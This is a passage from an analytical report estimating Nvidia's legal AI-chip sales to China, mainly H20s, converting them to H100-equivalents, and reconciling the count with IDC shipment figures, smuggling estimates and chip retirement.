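A wrong price shifts every quarter's count in the same direction, but other errors can cancel out in the total. For example, an analyst might attribute too much of Nvidia's revenue to the H20 in one quarter and too little in the next.

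Epoch AI's figures for 2024 show how much this matters. Its central estimates for the four quarters add up to 963,000 H20s, and each quarter's 90% interval runs from about 23% below the central estimate to 30% above it. The price range alone accounts for 18% below and 22% above. Unrelated errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the range for the year takes three steps:

1. **Separate the other errors from the price error.** √(23² − 18²) ≈ 14% below, and √(30² − 22²) ≈ 20% above.
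2. **Shrink the other errors.** Over four quarters of similar size, independent errors fall by a factor of √4, to about 7% and 10%.
3. **Put the price error back at full size.** √(18² + 7²) ≈ 19% below, and √(22² + 10²) ≈ 24% above.

| Assumption about the quarterly errors | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| All shared, so the ends simply add up | 740,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Price error shared, the rest independent | 780,000 | 1,200,000 |
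| All independent | 850,000 | 1,110,000 |

Adding up all the low ends and all the high ends makes the range about a fifth too wide, because it assumes that every error went in the same direction in every quarter. Treating the quarters as independent is a bigger mistake, because it makes the range more than a third too narrow. The correct range may be closer to the first row than the calculation suggests, because Epoch AI also used the same 13% revenue share throughout the year.

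Errors for different chips have less in common. The low column's total would be right only if analysts had overestimated the sales of every chip by a wide margin. Applying the square-root rule to the distances from the central column, in thousands of chips, gives:

- Below: √(28² + 22² + 360² + 34²) ≈ 363
- Above: √(37² + 28² + 140² + 47²) ≈ 155

The combined range is therefore 1.44 million to 1.96 million. Adding up the columns gives a range about a third wider, 1.36 million to 2.06 million.

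The total is approximate, partly because the H20 range is a judgement about which prices and revenue figures are credible, not a 90% interval. Some errors could also affect several chips at once. If Taiwanese server makers handled many of the sales, counts based on China revenue would be too low for all of those chips. Rounding the range to 1.4–2.0 million leaves a little room for such errors.

Almost all of the uncertainty on the low side comes from the H20, so knowing exactly how many A800s and H800s Nvidia sold would barely reduce it.

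### Converting to H100-equivalents

ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate converts about 1.5 million H20s into 224,000 H100-equivalents, while 116,000 H800s make 116,000. One H800 therefore counts as much as nearly seven H20s. Using the same conversion rates on the central counts gives:

| Chip | Units | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 121,000 | 0.315 | 38,000 |
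| H800 | 116,000 | 1 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1,465,000 | 0.1496 | 219,000 |
| H200 | 105,000 | 1 | 105,000 |
| Total | 1,807,000 | – | 478,000 |

Combining the ranges as before gives roughly 410,000 to 540,000 H100-equivalents. The H800 and H200 make up 12% of the chips but 46% of the computing power, about the same share as the H20. So the H200's uncertain price, which hardly affects the estimated number of chips, noticeably affects this estimate.

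ChinaTalk's total for legal purchases is similar, at about 463,000 H100-equivalents, but it includes 62,000 from A100s that China bought before the October 2022 rules and 22,000 from AMD's chips. Without those, it falls to 378,000. This report's count is 373,000 before adding the H200, and the difference comes from correcting the H20 figure. ChinaTalk left out the H200 because Nvidia's orders were still unresolved in April 2026.

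Its 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000 is wide mainly because Nvidia sold the A100 all over the world, which makes it hard to tell how many went to China.

### Why the measure undervalues the H20

H100-equivalents leave out memory speed, which often limits a chip more than arithmetic does when it runs a language model.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads all the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory. With a model of 70 billion weights stored at one byte each, an H100, which reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second, can write about 48 tokens per second for a single user. An H20 reads 4.0 trillion bytes per second and can write about 57. The H20 is 19% faster with only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed because memory speed is mainly what limits both chips.

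The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. Each weight takes about two operations per user, a multiplication and an addition. An H20 can do 296 trillion operations per second, or 74 for every byte it reads, so calculation becomes the bottleneck at around 37 users. An H100 reaches that point at around 295 users.

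Long conversations restore some of the H20's advantage. The chip stores a separate record of each conversation and has to reread it for every new token, so adding users also increases memory traffic.

Measured by memory speed, the 1,465,000 H20s would equal about 1.75 million H100s, eight times the 219,000 in the table. The table's figure is the better guide for training and for reading long prompts, because both depend mostly on arithmetic speed. For answering users, the H20s are equivalent to many more than 219,000 H100s, but how many more depends on the model and the number of users per chip. ChinaTalk itself warns that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at this work.

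### IDC's 2.2 million Nvidia cards

About 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in calendar 2025, according to IDC figures in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (April 2026), which drew on Reuters. Nvidia accounted for around 2.2 million, or 55%.

The revenue method gives about 500,000 H20s for the same year, 1.7 million fewer than the other count. That total includes about 96,000 in January, 404,000 in the quarter to 27 April and a few thousand sold under licence later.

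A wrong price can't explain the gap between 500,000 chips and 2.2 million cards. Nvidia earned about $5.8 billion from those 500,000 chips. Spread over 2.2 million cards, that would be about $2,650 each, which is probably less than an H20 cost to make.

IDC's next figures help narrow down the cause. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier. That implies about 1.21 million in the first half of 2025. If IDC hasn't revised its 2025 total, the other 990,000 or so shipped in the second half of that year.

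| Period | IDC | Revenue method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 1,210,000 | 500,000 | 710,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 990,000 | About 5,000 | 985,000 |
| January to June 2026 | 678,000 | Few or none | About 678,000 |

The gap was just as large when Nvidia was selling almost no H20s or H200s to China, so a miscount of those chips can't be the main cause. IDC's figure also fell by about 530,000 between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, close to the 500,000 H20s that Nvidia could no longer sell. This is consistent with IDC counting about as many H20s as the revenue method does, plus roughly 700,000 other cards every six months. The second half of 2025 fits this pattern less well.

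### Possible reasons for the gap

Lower-grade cards are the most likely explanation. Nvidia announced the L20, a lesser data centre card for China, alongside the H20, and it also has other cards that can run AI models. IDC didn't specify which products it included, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same figures.

Nvidia's revenue is high enough to include the missing 985,000 cards only if they were cheap. Customers headquartered in China spent $6.0 billion on all Nvidia products in the two quarters to January 2026, roughly the second half of 2025. If all of that had gone to the missing cards, their average price would have been about $6,100. These customers also bought gaming cards and networking equipment, so the real average was probably lower. At $3,000 each, the missing cards would account for about half of the revenue.

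Smuggled chips could explain a smaller part. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought 312,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. That would be 312,000 chips (18% of the 1.7 million) if they were all H100s or H200s, but only about 125,000 (7%) if they were all B200s, a newer chip with 2.5 times the computing power. Even the top of ChinaTalk's range, 565,000, would cover only a third. 凤凰网 notes that IDC didn't say whether its figure included the B200 and the newer B300, neither of which Nvidia could legally sell in China.

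Server makers may have held some H20s for months before shipping them in finished machines. Nvidia would then have recorded the sale in 2024 and IDC the shipment in 2025. But Nvidia sold only 1.46 million H20s to China between February 2024 and April 2025. Even if server makers had shipped all of them in 2025, IDC's figure would still be 740,000 higher.

IDC might also define the Chinese market differently, for example by including chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. ChinaTalk puts these offshore chips at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, or around 410,000 chips if they were all B200s. Adding the largest central estimate for smuggled chips brings the total to about 720,000. That leaves a million cards unexplained, and the offshore estimate covers several years, not only 2025.

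IDC's figures for Chinese companies are close to those from other sources. It counts 812,000 Huawei chips for 2025, compared with about 800,000 in Epoch AI's estimate. For Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, IDC counts 116,000 cards, and the company's annual report gives sales of 117,436 units.

IDC's figure for AMD is also high. It puts AMD's 2025 shipments in China at about 160,000 cards, almost five times the 32,500 that ChinaTalk gives for all sales of AMD's China-specific chip. IDC's method doesn't seem to inflate every company's figure, but its figures for both American companies are higher than other counts, so lower-grade Nvidia cards can't be the whole explanation.

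The choice of count changes who appears to lead the market. Replacing IDC's Nvidia figure with 500,000 would cut Nvidia's 2025 share from 55% to about 22% and raise the Chinese companies' combined share from 41% to about 71%. IDC's figure may be a fair count of all the Nvidia cards Chinese customers use for AI, but it is a poor basis for estimating computing power. Treating all 2.2 million cards as H20s would give 329,000 H100-equivalents for the year, but the H20s Nvidia sold were equivalent to about 75,000.

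### Adding this count to a national estimate

Legal sales are only one part of China's computing power. Adding ChinaTalk's figures for the A100 and AMD's chips brings the total for all legal purchases to about 563,000 H100-equivalents. The other parts of the country's computing power can overlap with this count or with each other.

This count excludes smuggled chips, so an analyst can add a separate estimate of them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's total is 452,000. Both figures estimate the same chips, so an analyst can add only one of them. ChinaTalk's figure already includes 140,000 chips for 2024, an estimate from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025).

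The evidence behind the smuggling estimates shouldn't be added to the total either. Court cases and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which are already part of Epoch AI's 660,000. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap of about $3 billion may be smuggled chips, but the smuggling estimates are meant to cover those too.

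Some datasets now include both legal and smuggled chips. On 30 April 2026, for example, Epoch AI added smuggled Nvidia chips to its data on who owns AI chips. Adding a separate smuggling estimate to China's total from the newer data would count those chips twice.

Individual chips can be hard to categorise. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) found an October 2026 university procurement result listing two H200s at 437,350 yuan (about $65,600) each. The price alone doesn't show whether the chips were imported under licence.

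**Chips that Chinese companies run abroad.** ChinaTalk's 1.03 million H100-equivalents include data centres that Chinese companies built overseas and capacity they rent from others. This report's count can include some of the same hardware, because revenue by customer headquarters includes chips that Chinese companies buy for use abroad. The overlap is probably smaller for the H20 than for the A800 and H800.

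An analyst also has to decide whether the national total means chips in China or chips that Chinese companies can use. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million uses the second definition and falls to about 1.8 million without the offshore chips. Epoch AI describes its 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents as roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million, close to ChinaTalk's figure without offshore chips.

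**Retired hardware.** Neither ChinaTalk nor Epoch AI subtracts chips that have failed or gone out of use. Epoch AI expects the omission to make little difference worldwide, because recent sales are so much larger than older ones. That reasoning is weaker for China's legal purchases, since Nvidia sold about a third of their computing power before the October 2023 ban.

Epoch AI estimates that a chip typically lasts three to six years. If every chip lasted exactly three years, all the A800s and H800s would have been out of use by the end of October 2026, removing 154,000 of the 478,000 H100-equivalents. If every chip lasted six years, all of them could still be running.
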